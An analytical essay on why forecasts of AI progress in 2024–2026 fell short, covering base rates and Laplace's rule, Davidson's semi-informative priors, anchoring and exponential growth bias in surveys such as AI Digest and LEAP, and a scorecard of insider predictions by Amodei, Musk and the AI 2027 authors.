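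No published score measured partial progress on the Navier-Stokes problem or the Riemann hypothesis. Their solutions came years before most forecasters expected, but the solutions alone cannot show whether AI's mathematical ability jumped in 2026 or had been rising steadily to that level.

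## Did base rates and reference classes mislead forecasters?

Several of the biggest misses came from forecasters who expected AI to improve more slowly than it was already improving. A common explanation is that superforecasters habitually start from a base rate, which psychologists call taking the outside view. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the details of the case, such as the plan and the obstacles.

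Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued for the outside view in 1993, partly with a story about Kahneman. He had joined a team writing a school curriculum, and its members expected to finish within 18 to 30 months. Then one member, an expert on curricula, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

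People planning a project tend to overlook the many ways it could stall, but the record of similar projects includes those delays. Tetlock found a similar advantage for simple methods in politics. In his long study, published in 2005, experts could not beat rules that extended recent trends.

### How tournaments can reward caution

The XPT's individual forecasters knew far more than the public, but they also failed to beat a trend rule, or even a rule that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute puts educated members of the public 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Because most of the quantities barely changed, the forecasters' extra knowledge did not make them more accurate than the rules.

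A tournament with mostly slow-moving questions can reward caution that fails on fast-moving ones. Suppose a big change happens on 5% of ordinary questions but on 60% of questions about a fast-moving field (the numbers are invented). A cautious forecaster gives every change a 5% chance. A bolder one correctly gives 60% in the fast-moving field but gives 15% elsewhere, which is too high. The table shows their expected Brier scores, where lower is better.

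| Share of questions about the fast-moving field | Cautious forecaster | Bolder forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| 2% | 0.057 | 0.061 |
| 10% | 0.097 | 0.076 |

The cautious forecaster wins as long as fewer than about 3% of the questions are fast-moving. An organiser who picked the top scorer from such a tournament would have the wrong person for questions about AI. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters using mostly political questions, so something similar could have happened there, but the example doesn't show that it did.

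The two simple rules produce very different AI forecasts. At the end of June 2022, the MATH record was 50.3%. A forecaster who assumed no change would have predicted 50.3% for the end of 2024, about 45 points too low. A straight line from 6.9% in August 2021 through the new record reaches 100% in mid-2023, so a forecaster who extended the trend would have predicted 100% for the end of 2024, about 5 points too high.

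Extending a trend also worked on a question about AI's own forecasting ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model on ForecastBench, the institute's forecasting test for AI systems, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). AI systems were improving by about 0.016 a year. A linear extrapolation had AI matching superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably matched them. Extending a past trend is also an outside view, so forecasters could rely on history without expecting slow progress.

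### Laplace's rule and the Riemann hypothesis

A base rate is harder to find for something that has never happened. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases. Suppose an event has a constant but unknown chance of happening each year, and that at the outset every value from 0% to 100% is equally plausible. After n years without the event, the chance of one more year without it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For m more years we multiply m such fractions, and most of the terms cancel, leaving (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the event happens within the next m years is therefore

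m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, so at the start of 2026 it had been open for about 166 years. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 ÷ 168, or 0.6%, chance of a proof during 2026, and even odds only after another 167 years. The Metaculus users whose median forecast was 2059 were far more optimistic, so they cannot have relied on this base rate alone.

Laplace's rule uses only the problem's age to estimate the chance of a proof, so it can't account for evidence of AI progress. If 2026 had passed without a proof, the estimate for 2027 would have fallen slightly, to 1 ÷ 169, however much AI had improved in the meantime. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported such progress. AI models had solved more than half of the First Proof problems, a set of research-level questions, with varying degrees of autonomy.

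The rule also gives absurd answers at the start of a new effort. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). With n = 0, it implies that the researchers who founded the field in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure is 83% if we count in two-year periods and 99% if we count in months. But the length of the period hardly matters for an old problem. Counting in months still gives 0.6% for the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

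### Counting effort instead of years

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, using common sense and several reference classes. He calls the result a semi-informative prior. If the first-trial chance is 1 in N, and n trials have since failed, his standard version gives

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

for the next m trials. Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. In 2020, after 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. With Davidson's preferred N of 300, the chance was 4%.

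Davidson also defined trials in units other than calendar years. A trial can be a 1% increase in all the research done so far, or in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. The faster these grow, the more trials fit into a year. In his high-spending scenario, the 16 years from 2020 to 2036 contain more than a third as many computing trials as the previous 64 years, compared with a quarter as many calendar-year trials.

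| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, and he found anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

We can do something similar for the Riemann hypothesis by treating an average past year's work on it as one trial and using Laplace's rule. This is simpler than Davidson's method, which counts percentage increases because nobody knows even the order of magnitude of the effort required. The amounts of work below are invented.

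| Work done in 2026, compared with an average past year | Chance of a proof in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The same | 0.6% |
| 10 times as much | 5.6% |
| 100 times as much | 37% |

Anyone using this table in January 2026 would have had to guess how much useful mathematical work AI was about to do. That guess matters far more than the problem's age, and the historical record of conjectures doesn't help forecasters make it.

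Davidson acknowledges that his method omits how close researchers are to their goal and how fast they are approaching it, which some people consider the most important evidence. A reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a guide to the method, called the method useless, arguing that AI research had no clear first trial.

One XPT forecast looks much like a calendar-year base rate. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the domain experts gave it 9%. Davidson's formula, with N at 300 and trials counted in years, gives about 2% for AGI itself over the same period. The similarity doesn't prove that the superforecasters used a base rate, and the tournament question hasn't resolved yet.

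### One question in three reference classes

Every question belongs to many reference classes, and their base rates can differ widely. Suppose that in January 2026 someone asked whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027.

| Reference class | Record | Chance by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Bold public claims about AI | 1 of 5 came true | 20% |
| Famous open problems | Half solved within 117 years | 1.2% |
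| AI benchmarks | Saturation within one to three years | About 50% |

The record of bold claims comes from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI". The sample is hand-picked and tiny, with only five verdicts by September 2026. The failures included a claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one success, Olympiad gold, was also the only claim about mathematics. A forecaster could therefore find one success out of one by counting only claims about mathematics, or none out of eighteen by using Brooks's list of self-driving promises.

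The figure for open problems comes from *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, in which Bergal used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. A half-life of 117 years means a 0.6% chance of resolution each year. Laplace's rule gives the same figure for the Riemann hypothesis, but only because of that problem's age. For a problem that has been open for 20 years, Laplace's rule gives 4.5%, while Bergal's curve gives 0.6% at any age. Bergal warns that the list is biased in several ways. For example, people may remember an old conjecture mainly because someone solved it, and the hardest conjectures may be the most famous.

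For benchmarks, the calculation uses Epoch AI's range of one to three years for saturation, treats every date in that range as equally likely, and counts from January 2026. Counting from the Olympiad gold of July 2025 instead raises the chance to 75%. For a problem from 1859, it isn't clear when to start counting, or whether to start at all. Most benchmark questions have answers that researchers already know, and models can often solve some of them from the beginning.

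The three reference classes give estimates that differ by a factor of about 40. In January 2026 there was a good argument for the lowest estimate, because the Riemann hypothesis is a famous open problem and that class has the best data. But almost all the data came from years when people worked without AI, and a forecaster could have known in advance that this was changing. That was a reason to go above 1.2%, although it didn't show how far above.

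Nobody has to choose a single class. Davidson recommends listing several and weighting them by relevance. Suppose a forecaster gave open problems a weight of 60%, bold claims 30% and benchmarks 10%. The combined forecast is

0.6 × 1.2% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.1 × 50% = 11.7%

The class with the most weight contributes less than one percentage point to the forecast. Nearly all of the forecast comes from the two classes the forecaster trusts less, so small changes in their weights can change it a lot. Raising the benchmarks' weight from 10% to 20%, and lowering the weight of open problems by the same amount, brings the forecast to about 17%.

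The weights should also change as results come in. Suppose the same forecaster had given the same three probabilities to the Navier-Stokes problem, which OpenAI solved in September 2026. Bayes' rule multiplies each class's weight by the probability that class implied for the result, then rescales the weights to total 100%. The weight on open problems falls from 60% to 6%, while bold claims rise to 51% and benchmarks to 43%. With the three base rates unchanged, the forecast for another such problem rises from 12% to 32%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later. A forecaster who had used only the class of open problems could not have shifted weight to another class.

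Real forecasters stayed closer to the historical record. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. One solution in 25 years implies a base rate of about 2% for half a year, so their forecast was only somewhat higher, even after the First Proof results. Strict resolution rules like LEAP's would explain part of the low figure.

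### Halfway between the old trend and the new

A forecaster who extends a trend has to decide how much of the past to use. In early 2025, Todd often aimed halfway between the old trend and the new one, though he expected the causes of progress to continue. He argued that March that four of them, including larger training runs and longer reasoning, would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Of the numerical forecasts he published with that argument, he counts about three as on track and three or four as too slow.

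Forecasting a pace halfway between the old and new trends was reasonable. On the ECI, the old pace was 6 points a year and the new one is 14. If both are equally likely to continue, a forecast of 10 will be off by 4 points a year either way, for a squared error of 16. A forecast of 6 or 14 will be off by either 0 or 8 points, for an average squared error of 32. The midpoint is the best single forecast by this measure, but a forecaster who can give a full distribution does better to put some probability near each trend.

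Todd also says he gave too little weight to a further acceleration. A forecaster who considers only a return to the old trend or a continuation of the new one leaves out any pace faster than the current one. If we add a third possible pace of 20 points a year (an invented figure) and treat all three as equally likely, the average rises from 10 to 13.3.

Expecting a return to the old trend is sometimes right. The MATH record moved back towards its long-run trend in the year after Minerva, but the ECI kept moving further from its old trend after the first reasoning models. In early 2025, forecasters had only a few months of data to tell the two kinds of change apart.

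### Does forecasting skill carry over to AI?

In the XPT, superforecasters matched the domain experts overall but did worse on AI, which suggests that forecasting skill is not fully general. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including AI, so good short-term records didn't support either side of the dispute about those risks. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) had already warned that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

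The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Some of the benchmark's questions come from prediction sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and software generates the rest from records of subjects such as economic statistics, share prices and armed conflicts. The institute notes that AI may have an advantage on the generated questions, because they involve looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates.

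Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The institute adjusts for this statistically but agrees that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

AI has also done well in live competition with people. In the Metaculus Cup, humans and AI systems forecast about fifty questions each season, such as who would win an election in Nepal (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). De Neufville reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on 20 August (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds such systems, but the leaderboard is public.

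The ForecastBench announcement gives no separate score for questions about AI progress, so parity on the benchmark does not show that forecasting skill carries over to them. The evidence that it doesn't comes mainly from individual misses. Alexander calls AI "a forecasting anomaly" because techniques that work in other fields seem to fail there, and says that both AI forecasters and the best human forecasters have underestimated AI progress. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem. Comparing each system's score on a fixed set of AI questions with its score on politics and economics would provide much better evidence than a list of misses.

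Skill at forecasting AI doesn't seem to carry over well to politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, discusses *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*. Most of its technical forecasts held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves as they reasoned and then develop into agents, but its forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. Nardo thinks people who forecast AI capability well did so largely by extending straight lines on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. There is often no such line for political change.

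## Did forecasters anchor on past and outdated benchmark scores?

Forecasts of AI capability usually start from a number, such as the latest benchmark record. Suppose the best time horizon was one hour four months ago, is two hours today, and will keep doubling every four months (invented numbers). It will then be 16 hours a year from now. A forecaster who calculates 16 but settles on nine because 16 seems too far from today's two hours is anchoring. One who expects the horizon to keep growing by one hour every four months predicts five hours, an error psychologists call exponential growth bias. One who missed the latest result starts from one hour, doubles it three times and predicts eight.

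All of these forecasts are too low, so we can't tell the cause of a miss from its size. It helps to know which figures the forecasters had seen, and the AI Digest survey's organisers published what they had shown participants.

### Anchoring on a number

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who got a 10 and 45% among people who got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect of the number on their estimates.

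People can also anchor on their own unfinished arithmetic. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and asked another group to estimate the same product written in the opposite order, starting from 1. The median answers were 2,250 and 512, and the correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently did the first few multiplications and then adjusted upwards by far too little.

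In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated a 1995 anchoring study with 36 groups of participants, using four questions such as the population of Chicago. They found the effect in every group on every question, and it was larger than in the original study. But *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Klein and colleagues told participants whether the true value was above or below the anchor, instead of asking them as the original study did. This gave participants real information that they should have used in their estimates.

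*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 measurements and found an average effect of 0.83 standard deviations, which remained large after a correction for unpublished studies. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or when participants had an incentive to be accurate. Anchoring is therefore well established, but the wheel-of-fortune experiment is not the best example of it because its anchor was random.

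A benchmark record is usually the best evidence a forecaster has, so staying close to it is often sensible. Anchoring would show up in AI forecasts as a consistent tendency to stay too close to the record, and the AI Digest survey doesn't show one. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents saw a record of 55% even after OpenAI had announced 71.7% for o3. Binksmith and colleagues did not count OpenAI's figure because o3 had five attempts at each problem, but by their rules the record had still risen to 62% in December. According to Epoch AI, some respondents with low forecasts seemed to be reasoning from the 55%. Yet the median forecast was 88%, seven points above the result. If respondents had expected the same gain on the logit scale starting from 62%, their median would have been 91%, even further from the result.

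The FrontierMath forecasts shifted even more. The median rose by about 40 points after the o3 announcement and ended up too high, which Epoch AI calls a slight overreaction. On RE-Bench, the respondents who relied most on past rates of improvement tended to forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2, and the actual score was 1.13.

Anchoring could still explain some of the older misses. The Hypermind forecasters started from a MATH record of 6.9% in 2021 and predicted 12.7% for June 2022. But someone who thought the problems were very hard would have given a similar answer. To tell these explanations apart, an organiser could randomly split a group in two and give each half a different true starting figure, such as the best model's score or the average score of the top five. If the halves made different forecasts even though everyone could look up both figures, anchoring would be the likely cause.

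Tversky and Kahneman also argued that anchoring makes people's ranges too narrow, because people start from their best guess and don't move far enough from it in either direction. In most of the studies they reviewed, about 30% of true values fell outside ranges meant to contain 98%. Two of Hypermind's four results in 2022 fell outside the 90% ranges, which is consistent with anchoring, although the software's limit on how wide distributions could be may have contributed. The AI Digest respondents' ranges were close to the right width.

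### Adding when the trend multiplies

The table extends the example from the start of this section. The straight line adds one hour every four months.

| Months from now | Doubling every four months | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 4 | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| 8 | 8 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 16 hours | 5 hours |
| 24 | 128 hours | 8 hours |

The straight line is only an hour too low after four months, but it is too low by a factor of 16 after two years. A forecaster who checks the line against the next result may think it is nearly right.

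In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people series of five growing numbers, or graphs of them, and asked them to extend the series by intuition. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct answer, and two thirds below a tenth of it. One series from this line of research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, in which each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so that five steps later it reaches 22,026.

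Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the typical mistake with a formula. If the true series multiplies by eᵇ at each step, people multiply by roughly

α × e^(βb)

where α is close to 1 and β is about 0.2 for numbers and 0.04 for graphs. For the series above, b is 1, so someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 instead of 2.72. After five steps they reach about 400. Even a straight line through the last two numbers reaches 613.

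Extra data did not help people extrapolate exponential growth in a 1978 study. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 students three, five or seven points from the same curves. When the points covered the same five years, estimates from seven points were about a third as high as estimates from three. Wagenaar and Timmers think people judge growth from the gaps between neighbouring points, and the gaps shrink as the points get closer together. If so, following every small model release could make AI progress look slower than checking once a year would, though these experiments did not involve AI.

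Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, treats the 1975 experiment as flawed research, so evidence from other studies is important. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The estimates rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7% on average.

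In another experiment, Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. One group estimated the number 15 days ahead directly. The other first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, and its final estimates were 173% higher. Knowing the doubling time therefore didn't prevent people from underestimating growth, and neither does knowing about the bias. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83% and 91% of participants expected other people to underestimate the number of cases, but most then did so themselves.

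#### The same error in AI forecasts

LEAP's time-horizon forecasts from spring 2026 look very much like straight-line extrapolations. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the trend was a doubling every 4.2 months. The remaining 8.4 months of the year allowed two more doublings, to 6 hours, which was Todd's forecast. On the same trend, the horizon had grown by 0.75 hours in the previous 4.2 months, and a straight line at that rate gives 3 hours. The medians of LEAP's three groups were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. However, the panelists may instead have expected the doubling time to lengthen to seven months, which would give almost the same answer.

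Todd made a similar mistake about benchmark scores. The rise from 2% to 4% that he underrated is 0.7 logits, which is close to a rise from 10% to 20% (0.8 logits) and much larger than one from 10% to 12% (0.2 logits). A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points makes the same error as someone who adds one hour to a time horizon that keeps doubling.

But misjudging exponential growth can't explain Todd's own miss on FrontierMath. His forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was well below a straight line through the earlier scores, and so was the experts' forecast for 2030. People who made only that mistake should have forecast near the line, so these forecasters must have expected progress to slow down.

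Forecasters had some reason to anchor on past scores, because growth that looks exponential often turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Wagenaar and Timmers told their students to assume that nothing would interfere with the growth, but AI forecasters can't be sure of that. Some of the shortfall in AI forecasts therefore came from a judgement about technology that turned out to be wrong, which better arithmetic would not have corrected.

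### Starting from an old figure

The AI Digest survey told respondents that the highest score so far on the hacking benchmark Cybench was 35%. Its organisers did not know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. If respondents had expected the same gain in logits from 45%, their median would have been 71%. The old figure therefore explains about half of the 20-point miss. Exponential growth bias probably explains little of the rest, because many of the respondents who gave reasons had not extrapolated from earlier scores.

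Revenue is a harder case. The survey's starting figure for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI's corrected figure for the end of the year was $6.4 billion. Tripling, the most that many respondents expected, gives:

3 × $4.7 billion = $14.1 billion

3 × $6.4 billion = $19.2 billion

Correcting the starting figure raises the forecast by about $5 billion but still leaves it $11.2 billion too low, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

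Respondents had enough information to make better forecasts. The survey listed OpenAI's revenue as $1.6 billion in December 2023 and $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's as $0.1 billion in September 2023 and a projected $1 billion by the end of 2024. The table extends those figures to the end of 2025 and leaves xAI at $0.1 billion.

| Method | Combined revenue at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
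| Same dollar growth each month | $9 billion |
| Median forecast | $16 billion |
| Three times the corrected figure | $19 billion |
| Same percentage growth each month | $25 billion |
| Result | $30 billion |

The median forecast falls between those for straight-line growth and steady percentage growth, as we would expect from people who underestimate exponential growth but don't ignore it. But the survey also showed forecasters that OpenAI's revenue had risen only from $3.4 billion to $3.6 billion between June and August, which was a fair reason to expect slower growth. Using the August figure need not have lowered the forecasts of anyone who noticed its date, because the steady-growth forecast of $25 billion uses it too. Even that forecast was too low because revenue growth sped up.

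LEAP's forecast of AI use at work is the clearest case of a bad starting figure. Panelists expected use to double, which from the revised figure would have given about 8% of work hours, well above the actual 5.7%.

A starting figure can also be too high. The 24% that respondents saw for o3 on FrontierMath was an estimate based on OpenAI's own tests, but Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%. This may partly explain why forecasts made after the announcement overshot.

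### A result expected after 2030

Forecasters can also be out of date about what current models can do, even when they haven't been given a wrong figure. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked when AI would match a top team of specialists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge, and most participants expected this after 2030. By April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and a partner organisation had found that o3 already matched such a team.

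A mistake about the pace of progress can hardly explain an error that large. If models were six months from the result when participants answered, a date after 2030 implies progress about ten times slower than what occurred. More likely, participants didn't know how good the models already were, or thought that matching the specialists was harder than it is. The institute concluded that experts were underestimating current models, so this is the strongest example of an outdated starting point, although the study doesn't show what each participant believed about those models.

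The error affected the participants' other forecasts. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper on the survey, reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the specialists on the test. Someone who thought AI was years away from matching them would have used the lower figure for the near future.

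The test result is also a miss selected from a larger set of forecasts. The institute asked about 13 scenarios for AI capability, and by April 2025 models had clearly reached one and probably a second. The generalists did better on a later question about how AI affects people's laboratory skills, rather than how models score on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that superforecasters predicted the results of a randomised trial of this effect more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak.

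## Would giving insiders more weight have helped?

Staff at AI developers often know models' scores months before release, so forecasters who relied on outdated figures might have done better to trust insiders more. On the LEAP panel, however, members from the AI industry made much the same forecasts as the other experts, though the few from leading developers may have kept confidential information out of their answers.

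### What insiders know

From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the company showed them. The list includes measurements from each stage of training, the computing power used in each stage, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic report from February 2026, also mentions private tests of research ability and a staff survey.

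Scores for unreleased models can help forecasters tell a one-off jump in capability from a change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the pace had not otherwise changed. He thinks the internal models' scores rule that out. Adding the most recent of those scores raises the estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate.

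Insiders also know how much computing power their company plans to use and whether a new training method has worked in trials. Outsiders have to infer this from the few figures companies publish. For example, Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the code was as good as before, AI coding tools must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

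### Why outsiders discount what insiders say

A developer that persuades people its technology is improving quickly can attract more customers and investors. Sincere insiders may be biased too, because people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company. Some of the agreement among employees that progress will be fast therefore existed before they were hired.

Staff surveys may also overstate how much AI helps. In November 2025 wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, quoted a comment on Anthropic's report that its heaviest users of AI felt about twice as productive, or more than three times on average. The commenter suspected that the figures were inflated. Another user didn't believe them, because a METR study had found that software developers overestimate how much AI speeds up their work.

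By April 2026, Anthropic's survey figure for employee productivity had risen to 4x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to publish the survey question and how long people spent answering it. A few weeks later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey cited there was weak evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

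Industry insiders' forecasts have also been wrong. Executives promised self-driving cars too early, even though they could see their own companies' test results.

### A scorecard

The table covers well-known public forecasts about AI capability from 2024 and early 2025 that came with a date. If someone made several on the same occasion, the table includes all of them, whether or not they came true. The quotations are from the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, held on 10 March 2025.

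| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | Probably 2025, or within two years | Missed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | A model that could help unskilled people make dangerous weapons | "may actually hit that this year" | Anthropic adopted the matching safeguards in May 2025, as a precaution |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | "in three to six months" | About half of Anthropic's merged code after seven months |
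| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes "essentially all of the code" | "in twelve months, we may be" there | No agreed measure |
| Amodei, March 2025 | Models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields | Two to four years, with 70% to 80% confidence | Not due before March 2027 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A detailed scenario leading to superhuman AI | 2027 | Running at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace in August 2026 |

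Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, did not define his forecast precisely, but on any ordinary reading it was wrong, because even in November 2026 the two top-scoring models could not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Amodei's forecast about code is the most informative, because Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined it in detail in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He interpreted it generously, as a forecast about Anthropic alone. Seven months after the forecast, AI was writing 90% of the merged code on a few of the company's teams, but nearer 50% across the company. Including every throwaway script would have brought the company-wide figure closer to 90%. Greenblatt expected the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it.

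In an interview that autumn, Amodei said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic that AI wrote 90% of the code, but a moment later he narrowed the claim to "many teams". Greenblatt concluded that people should give little weight to Amodei's offhand remarks and more to precise statements in Anthropic's official documents, which go through more checks.

Greenblatt took Amodei's forecast to mean about a 65% chance within six months, which leaves 35% for what actually happened. He guessed that his own forecast would have scored a little over one bit better, meaning he would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability, or over 70%. But he made that guess after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than a recorded forecast.

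*AI 2027* is not strictly an insider forecast. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before, and none of the authors worked at an AI developer. The overall figure of 70% to 90% also combines very different results. Revenue grew faster than in the scenario, but Nardo points out that the scenario wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI developers into one centralised project by mid-2026.

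#### Testing Todd's rule

Todd found that company leaders were the only group that had mostly been too optimistic about the 18 months to October 2026, and only slightly. When leaders predicted that something would happen in six months, anyone who assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

The scorecard is consistent with this. Amodei's range of 3 to 6 months becomes 3 to 18 months, which includes Greenblatt's estimate of 9 to 15. At 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, an event that *AI 2027* put six months away would take about seven to nine months.

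But it is hard to see how the rule could have failed. Tripling Musk's two-year forecast extends it to April 2030, so even that forecast can't yet be judged wrong under the rule. Todd also derived the rule after seeing the results, and from a period of unusually fast progress. A real test would apply it to leaders' future predictions.

Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with being one of the few people to predict AI's progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The forecast was an impressive success, but Todd picked it after it had come true, so it is weak evidence of how often such forecasts are right.

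Amodei's review of his own record is too imprecise to tell us much. In 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". METR's 80% time horizon has been doubling every 4.2 months, so a forecast of it that was one year off would be wrong by a factor of about seven.

#### When insiders sounded too cautious

Insiders don't always exaggerate. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from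 one of the private figures.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic's safety policy set the threshold at a factor of two, so the company had a reason to stay below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's models had already crossed their early warning threshold by July. A company may therefore have an incentive to describe its progress as fast to investors and slow to regulators.

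### People close to the field changed their minds both ways

If company insiders are hard to trust, forecasters could rely instead on independent specialists who follow the developers closely. These specialists have also misjudged the pace of progress, though not all in the same direction.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, lengthened its timelines in late 2025 when it released a new forecasting model, then shortened them three months later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI developer would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

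Part of the change came from new data. Kokotajlo had thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, and he revised that to every four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That was a judgement about how to interpret the numbers, which nobody could have made from the trend line alone. One year is 1.6 doublings short of three years, so at four months per doubling this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

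Greenblatt's estimates went down and came back up:

| Date | Chance that AI fully automates AI research by about the start of 2029 |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% |
| August 2025 | 15% |
| March 2026 | About 26% |

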